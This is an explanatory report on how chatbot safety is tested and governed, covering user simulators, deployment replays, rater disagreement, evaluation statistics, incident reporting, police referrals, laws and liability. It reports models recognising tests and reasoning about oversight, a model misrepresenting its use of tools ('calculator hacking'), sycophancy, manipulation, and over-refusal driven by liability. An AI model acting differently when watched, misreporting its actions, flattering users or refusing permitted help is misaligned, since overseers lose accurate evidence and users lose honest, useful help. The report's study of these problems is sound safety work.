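*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared seven user simulators with people doing the same tasks in 1,000 real conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Simulators built on general-purpose models wrote between 309 and 2,102 words, praised the chatbot more and volunteered more about themselves, while a simulator trained on real users' messages wrote 90 words.

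These simulated users were generally easier to deal with, so a test that relies on them may make a chatbot look better than it is. A medical chatbot that never asks for missing details could do well with a simulated patient who volunteers everything, then fail with real patients who leave details out.

The error can also go the other way. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations underestimated chatbots' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They represented speakers of African American and Indian English least well. Many safety tests depend on simulations of people in crisis, which neither study set out to test.

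### Replaying ordinary conversations

*DelusionEval* replayed conversations that had gone badly. If a company replays a random sample instead, it can estimate how often a fault will occur. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. It takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, from users who allow this use, and removes identifying details.
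2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply.
3. An automatic audit looks for new kinds of fault, and a judge model counts the known kinds.
4. After release, the company repeats the count on real conversations and compares it with the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecast how common 20 kinds of fault would be in GPT-5.4 and also tested the method on earlier models. It reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model. But they beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where a fault became at least 1.5 times more or less common.

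The method replaces only one reply. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in early experiments with several turns, but delusions and attachment can build up over hundreds of messages.

Outside researchers rarely have access to such conversations. As a substitute, the OpenAI team replayed 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. This raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better, so they are only a rough guide.

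### Who decides what is harmful

All these methods need a definition of a bad reply. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) studies how much people disagree about this, using ratings of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation, not counting those the researchers excluded for careless work. Most safety datasets use three to five raters per conversation.

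In the more detailed part, 104 Americans each rated the chatbot's last reply in 350 conversations by answering 16 questions on topics such as harmful advice, bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe". This rule is cautious, but it makes false alarms more likely. A rater who wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of the questions, at random, would call about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

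In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when they returned. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 raters called this unsafe, 35 called it safe, and the rest were unsure. About 70% of Black raters called it unsafe. The figure for White raters is 36% in that paper and 44% in another paper on the same data.

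A majority vote reduces all this to the label "unsafe", discarding the size of the minority and the difference between the groups. If a company drew five people at random from this pool, there would be about a one-in-three chance that fewer than three of them would call the reply unsafe. A panel of White raters like those in this pool would probably not have reached a majority for "unsafe".

Across all the conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear differences between most ethnic groups once they held the other characteristics constant. But when they combined characteristics, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Age also made a clear difference, but the paper's text contradicts one of its captions about the direction.

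Indigenous raters responded most strongly to the severity of the content. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% for harmless conversations to 53% for extreme ones, compared with a rise of 11 points for White raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous, so this result needs repeating with more people.

*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the majority vote on the 350 conversations with the verdicts of Google's safety experts.

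| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The experts and the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations, nearly always because the experts were stricter. For example, the experts flagged a cheerful chat about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July because fireworks are regulated goods. They also cited bias over inherited characteristics about twice as often as the crowd did, while the crowd cited harmful advice more often.

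Wang and colleagues argue that the crowd and the experts differ in expertise, and that the crowd is not simply less accurate. The experts know the company's policy, while a diverse crowd may notice insults that a few specialists miss. This argument is convincing for insults, but less so for factual questions such as whether a dose is lethal, which a vote can't settle.

Some disagreement among raters is error. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) criticises the habit of treating all of it as error. A company still has to decide whether to release the chatbot, but it can keep each group's ratings and look at the replies that one group finds much more harmful than the others do.

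### Judge models and Cohen's kappa

Companies can't pay 104 people to read every test reply, so they usually have a language model score them. Researchers check the model by comparing its scores with people's on a sample. The simple percentage of agreement can be misleading. If people rate 95% of replies safe, a model that labels every reply safe will agree with them 95% of the time but miss every unsafe reply.

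Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The same formula works for any two sets of labels, such as those of the crowd and the experts above. They agreed on 46% + 20% = 66% of conversations. The crowd majority called 76% safe and the experts 50%. If both had given out those labels at random, they would have agreed on (0.76 × 0.50) + (0.24 × 0.50) = 50%. So:

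kappa = (0.66 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.32

This is a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues' own measure, which compares individual raters with the experts, is lower, at 0.20. The judge that labels everything safe has a kappa of 0.

A high kappa shows only that the judge agrees with the chosen labels. If those labels came from a majority vote, the judge can score well without reflecting the minority's ratings. *Annotation alignment* (2024) therefore compared language models' ratings with those of the diverse raters in the DICES dataset.

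Judges can also have the same faults as the model they score. A judge that favours agreement, as reward models sometimes do, could score a sycophantic chatbot highly. OpenAI used GPT-5 to judge later models in the same series. OpenAI had validated these judges before, but two related models may still miss the same problem, and running the judge again would not reveal it.

A judge model from another company is a useful check, although it may have been trained on similar text. People should also read a random sample of the replies the judge passed. If they read only the flagged ones, they will find its false alarms but not the harmful replies it missed.

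### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose a chatbot fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound.

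| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 180 | 1 in 60 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

In SafetyKit, the word list flagged none of the smaller BlenderBot's 180 replies to small talk. With a sample this small, the chatbot could still use a listed word in as many as 1 in 60 such replies.

The formula assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 600,000 tests. It also assumes that the tests are independent. A developer could make 300,000 tests by rewording 1,000 scenarios 300 times each, but if failure depends mainly on the scenario, the true bound is closer to 3 in 1,000.

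OpenAI says its replays can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. In a product as widely used as ChatGPT, a fault that rare could still occur thousands of times a week.

### Why provoked failures don't give a rate

To avoid these enormous samples, a developer might test the chatbot only with messages likely to cause trouble. This finds more faults per test, but the failure rate then depends on which messages the developer chose.

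Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 is an attempt to provoke the chatbot, and that the chatbot fails in 20% of these and in 0.05% of ordinary conversations. In every 100,000 conversations, it would then fail in 2 provocative ones and about 50 ordinary ones. Halving the failure rate on provocative messages would reduce the total only from about 52 to 51, even though it would look like great progress in the test.

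Williams and colleagues compared their replay forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, a set of messages that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of banned content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the usual test predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance, and the replays did so 92% of the time.

Provocative tests are still necessary for rare and severe harms. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a million replays, but a red teamer might produce it in an afternoon. If the reply could help to kill someone, the company should fix the fault without waiting for an exact rate.

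### The tested model and the finished product

The model that developers test may also differ from the product that people use. Williams and colleagues measured this by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have produced faults at the same rate as real use, but the rates differed. Differences between the test set-up and the product caused most of the largest forecasting errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

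The replays also left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Memory can make real use differ from a test too, since even a short profile of the user can make a chatbot more sycophantic. A text-only test can't show what happens when a voice assistant mishears someone, as Siri did in the study of medical questions.

Even a perfect test before release can go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the rates of many faults varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Developers should therefore test the complete product, including its memory, filters and instructions, and, as the Grok incident showed, repeat the tests whenever they change any of these.

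### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it recognises it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort its own transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

These standard tests were mostly exam questions, coding tasks and scenarios designed to elicit cheating or deception. They often contained obvious signs that they were tests, such as a request to produce a file called "solution.py". A realistic message from an invented user in distress may be harder to recognise as a test.

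In tests for deception and cheating, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. A separate model also judged that this reasoning affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in the tests than in replayed conversations. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour, but these results make good behaviour in an artificial test weaker evidence of safety than the same behaviour in a replayed conversation.

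### Tests that changed a release, and one that missed

Meta's red teamers found that an unreleased chatbot failed in 66.8% of scenarios about child sexual exploitation and 54.8% of those about suicide and self-harm, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). The results became public in February 2026 as evidence in a New Mexico lawsuit. Meta said that it halted the release after the tests. The percentages don't measure how often ordinary teenagers would have received a harmful reply, but they were enough to show that the safeguards were inadequate.

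OpenAI postponed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would have allowed erotic conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that the company's age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT has roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, so the check could misclassify 12 million of them. OpenAI's advisers on well-being had also unanimously opposed the feature, so the age check's error rate may not have been the deciding factor. Testing only the chatbot's replies would have missed this problem, because replies written for adults become harmful when the age check lets children through.

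OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 that was off by a factor of 21 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The company forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later measured 35.2, even though it already knew about the fault from GPT-5.1 and was looking for it. This fault is fairly harmless, but an equally large underestimate of dangerous medical advice could lead a company to release a chatbot it should have held back.

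## Deciding on release, watching for harm, and legal duties

Tests can show how often a chatbot fails, but people still have to decide how much failure is acceptable. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) develops the eight matters that Dinan and colleagues listed in 2021 into a framework for that decision. It defines values broadly, as whatever people consider important in life, such as privacy or companionship.

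### A companion for lonely older people

Suppose a company has built a chatbot for people over 75 who live alone. It could work through the framework like this:

| Step | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | What is the chatbot for? | Conversation between visits from other people, not medical advice |
| Audience | Who will use it, including people it wasn't designed for? | People over 75, some with early dementia |
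| Foreseeable impact | Who could gain or lose? | Users may have happier evenings but phone their friends less |
| Investigation | What can the company measure first? | Loneliness and social contact in a trial with 200 people, half of them without the chatbot |
| Wider viewpoints | Who else should have a say? | Older people, relatives, carers and doctors |
| Policies | What limits will apply? | 500 users at first, and a plan for suspending the service |
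| Transparency | What must users know? | That it is a machine, who runs it and who can read their conversations |
| Feedback | How can people report problems? | By telephone as well as online |

Some of these answers conflict. The company can't tell that an 82-year-old widow sounds confused unless its software analyses her conversations, but she may speak freely only if she thinks nobody is listening. Her son might want an alert that she would hate him to get. The company might also want to train its next model on her chats. Bergman and colleagues point out that users may give up privacy now for a better system later, but at 82 she may never use it.

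She may also enjoy talking until three in the morning and regret it the next day. Bergman and colleagues suggest handling such conflicts with default settings. The chatbot could say goodnight at eleven unless she changes the default.

They also describe a rule of thumb called "value dams and flows". A designer drops anything that even a small group strongly opposes (a dam) and looks for features that many people value (a flow). If ten people in the trial were horrified that the chatbot could imitate a dead husband's voice, the company would drop the feature even if 80 liked it. The rule is less helpful when every option upsets someone, as with the alerts to relatives.

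Bergman and colleagues illustrate the framework with invented cases and do not test whether it makes releases safer. A company could answer every question and still release its product as planned. The framework would constrain the company more if the company wrote down beforehand which results would stop the release, such as a fall in visits from family.

### Staged release and withdrawal

Releasing a chatbot to a small share of users first limits the damage and can also produce good evidence about harm. If OpenAI gave a new model to a random 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users, 12 million people would have it, and a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 of them each week would produce about 120 cases a week. If an equally large group kept the old model and had 180 cases, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. This comparison works only if the company can detect the harm, and the harm may happen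 outside the chat.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. For downloadable models, Bergman and colleagues suggest using restrictive licences, releasing the model only on request, or publishing one version at a time. Reviewing requests can take a lot of work.

### Finding harm after release

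Companies can count worrying conversations among all their users, which nobody else can do. But they don't see what happens after the chat, and they choose what to publish. User reports reveal faults that no classifier was built to detect. However, someone with a delusion is unlikely to report the chatbot that confirms it, so relatives need a way to report problems too.

Public incident databases collect cases from news stories and official documents. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, includes *OpenAI's Letter to Minister Solomon* (O'Leary, 2026). These databases preserve details that companies might prefer people to forget, but most cases that never reach the press are missing. Doctors could fill part of the gap by asking patients about chatbots and recording the answers in a standard form.

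The reporting of drug side effects is a useful model. In the United States, manufacturers must report serious, unexpected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. Analysts then look for effects that come up unusually often with one drug, using the proportional reporting ratio:

PRR = (a ÷ A) ÷ (b ÷ B)

Here A is the number of reports about the drug, and a is how many of them mention the effect. B and b are the same counts for all other drugs. Suppose a similar database for chatbots held 1,000 reports about one product, 60 of which mentioned delusions, and 4,000 about other products, 80 of which mentioned delusions. The ratio would be 6% ÷ 2% = 3. Drug analysts often investigate ratios of 2 or more.

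A high ratio doesn't prove that the product causes delusions. People may report delusions more often for a chatbot if newspapers have already linked it to delusions. The ratio also can't show how common the harm is, because it leaves out everyone who used the product without reporting anything. Researchers can use prescriptions to estimate how many people took a drug, and can compare those patients with similar patients who didn't take it. Many drugs were also tested in trials with a comparison group before approval. Chatbot companies hold the usage figures for their products, and few health records show who used a chatbot.

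There is also no general duty to report harm from chatbots. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, but this rule may not cover a small companion app built on somebody else's model.

### When to warn the police

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people at her home and a school in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, as the South China Morning Post's *Canadian province prepares lawsuit against OpenAI after school mass shooting* (2026) reports. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. After human review, the company banned the account but didn't tell the police. O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required before contacting the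 police. The attacker had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The province alleges that reviewers recommended telling the police and managers refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested this claim, or the claim that one phone call could have prevented the attack. OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's chats, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

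OpenAI says it has since relaxed its criteria for reporting accounts, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would now report the banned account, though that is easier to say in hindsight. Canada's AI minister also asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A spokesperson didn't confirm to BetaKit that OpenAI would apply the new standard to old cases (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

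How sure should a company be before it calls the police? Let p be the chance that the user is really dangerous, B the harm that a correct report prevents on average, and C the harm that a false one causes. Reporting does more good than harm if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

If B is 50 times C, the threshold is about 2%. Of the people reported at exactly that level of risk, about 49 in 50 would not have hurt anyone. A threshold this low might suit a quiet check by a trained officer but not an armed raid, which does far more harm when the report is wrong.

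Reporting users to law enforcement can lead to very different outcomes. In Florida, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) reports that she had saved threatening messages from him, and that he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. In Brazil, a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators only the man's own messages (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The police file in Florida also lacked ChatGPT's replies. Companies should include the chatbot's replies in their reports, because these can show whether the user was writing a story or whether the chatbot encouraged him.

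OpenAI made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026, or about one for every 6 million weekly users. Rijo notes that the company didn't say how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing those figures.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI also sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual exploitation, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. The two totals are hard to compare, partly because OpenAI may send several child-safety reports about one user. American companies must report child sexual abuse material they find. For threats of violence, US law lets companies disclose messages in an emergency but leaves the safety standards to them, as Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) explains.

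Since the Tarasoff ruling of 1976, therapists in California have had a duty to protect people their patients threaten. A therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, but a company's reviewer may have only text from a stranger. As with talk of suicide, people whom a calm reply would have helped may also say nothing if they fear being reported.

Telling relatives is less drastic. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that parents who receive the distress alerts mentioned earlier learn only what they need to support their teenager and can't read the conversations. Adults should be able to choose their own contact, or none, unless somebody's life is in immediate danger.

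### Laws on companion chatbots

| Law | In force since | Main duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; follow a published procedure for suicidal users; give known minors a break reminder every three hours and protect them from sexual content | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
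| New York, AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Have a procedure for suicidal users; tell users at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a person | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | No manipulation, and no exploitation of age, disability or poverty, that is likely to cause significant harm | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
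| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Make clear that the chatbot is AI, unless this is obvious | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

The rules on disclosure are easy to follow but probably prevent little harm. Most users already know they are talking to a machine, and labelling a reply as AI did not protect people from sycophantic advice in the experiments described earlier. A reminder every three hours would reach even fewer users than the hourly notice discussed above.

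Crisis procedures matter more. From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures will show that a procedure exists, but not whether anyone got help. California's extra protections for minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, so companies have a reason to avoid finding out users' ages.

As introduced in the US Congress in 2025, the GUARD Act would require age checks and ban AI companions for minors. The CHAT Act would instead require a parent's consent. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

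### The states' lawsuits and the meaning of "product"

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and misled consumers about its safety. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want damages, penalties and court orders to change the product.

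OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with the states on rules for the whole industry (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). In August the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections, so the allegations may concern earlier versions. But the watchdog group Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

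The states are relying on consumer protection law, so their cases depend largely on what OpenAI told the public. Families who sue over a death usually have to show that the chatbot caused it. Many argue that the chatbot was a defective product, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful.

The main ruling so far came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas in its conversations. A missing age check would be a design defect, but a character's opinion about death might not be. The parties settled, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling, and other courts don't have to follow it.

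A San Francisco court is handling a group of private suits together under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The name does not mean the court has decided that ChatGPT is a product. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, expected three new suits to join the group in October.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Claimants must still prove a defect and a causal link, though courts can presume these in some difficult cases.

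### Age checks and parental controls

The simplest age check is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can give a false one. Other systems estimate age from a selfie or from how someone uses the account, or check an identity document. Estimates from a face can be wrong by several years, so they are least useful for telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

OpenAI's system mistook about 12% of minors for adults, as mentioned earlier. A stricter setting would catch more of them but would also restrict more adults. Suppose that ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 and 1.1 billion adult users, and that the system also mistakes 3% of adults for minors:

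- Minors it correctly restricts: 100 million × 0.88 = 88 million
- Adults it wrongly restricts: 1.1 billion × 0.03 = 33 million
- Adults as a share of everyone restricted: 33 ÷ (88 + 33) = about 27%

The 3% is invented, but the example shows why companies should publish both error rates. The 33 million adults would have to accept the version for teenagers or prove their age. Proving it may be hard for someone without a passport, and stored documents can leak. In 2025 Discord, a chat service, said that hackers might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents from one of its contractors.

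The harm from misjudging a user's age depends on what the teenage version leaves out. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would give teenagers less practical information about weapons, even if they show no violent intent. An adult hunter whom the system mistakes for a 16-year-old might then get no help with a rifle. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some new limits apply to everyone, so they need no age check.

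Parental controls avoid guessing, but they protect only children whose parents set them up, and a teenager can get around them by opening another account or using another chatbot. The controls help most in families that already talk about these things and least when a child is hiding a crisis.

### How liability changes a company's incentives

A company that earns money when users return may see little financial benefit in preventing a rare injury unless it can be held liable for it. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors about a year after Garcia sued it, and OpenAI announced parental controls soon after the Raine family sued it. Journalists and regulators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason for these changes.

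These changes also left the training objective as it was. A reward model learns from many ratings, which don't include court judgments, so liability will change what a company optimises only if managers turn it into a measure that can block a release, such as the number of dangerous replies per million conversations.

Liability can also lead companies to make their AI refuse too often. Suppose one medical answer in 10 million leads to a $5 million payout, for an expected cost of 50 cents an answer. A company that earns 1 cent from each would do better to refuse, even if the average user would have paid $5 for the answer. The company pays for the harm but receives almost none of the benefit, and few people sue over a refusal. Liability may help explain why OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over violence, decided to give all users less detail about past mass attacks, but the limits could also prevent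 attacks.

Courts can weaken this incentive by asking whether the company took reasonable care, rather than making it pay for every bad outcome. They could also treat a refusal that leaves someone in a crisis without help as a failure of care. Competition helps too, because users can leave a chatbot that refuses too much.

Compliance costs may also protect large companies from competitors. If tests, lawyers and reports cost $5 million a year, OpenAI would pay less than half a cent per weekly user, while an app with 100,000 users would pay $50 per user. But exempting small companies would leave out some of the riskiest products. PolyBuzz, which is far smaller than ChatGPT, used manipulative tactics most often in the test of goodbyes described earlier. Regulators could require every companion app to use standard tests and reporting forms, and reduce the cost by providing them for free.
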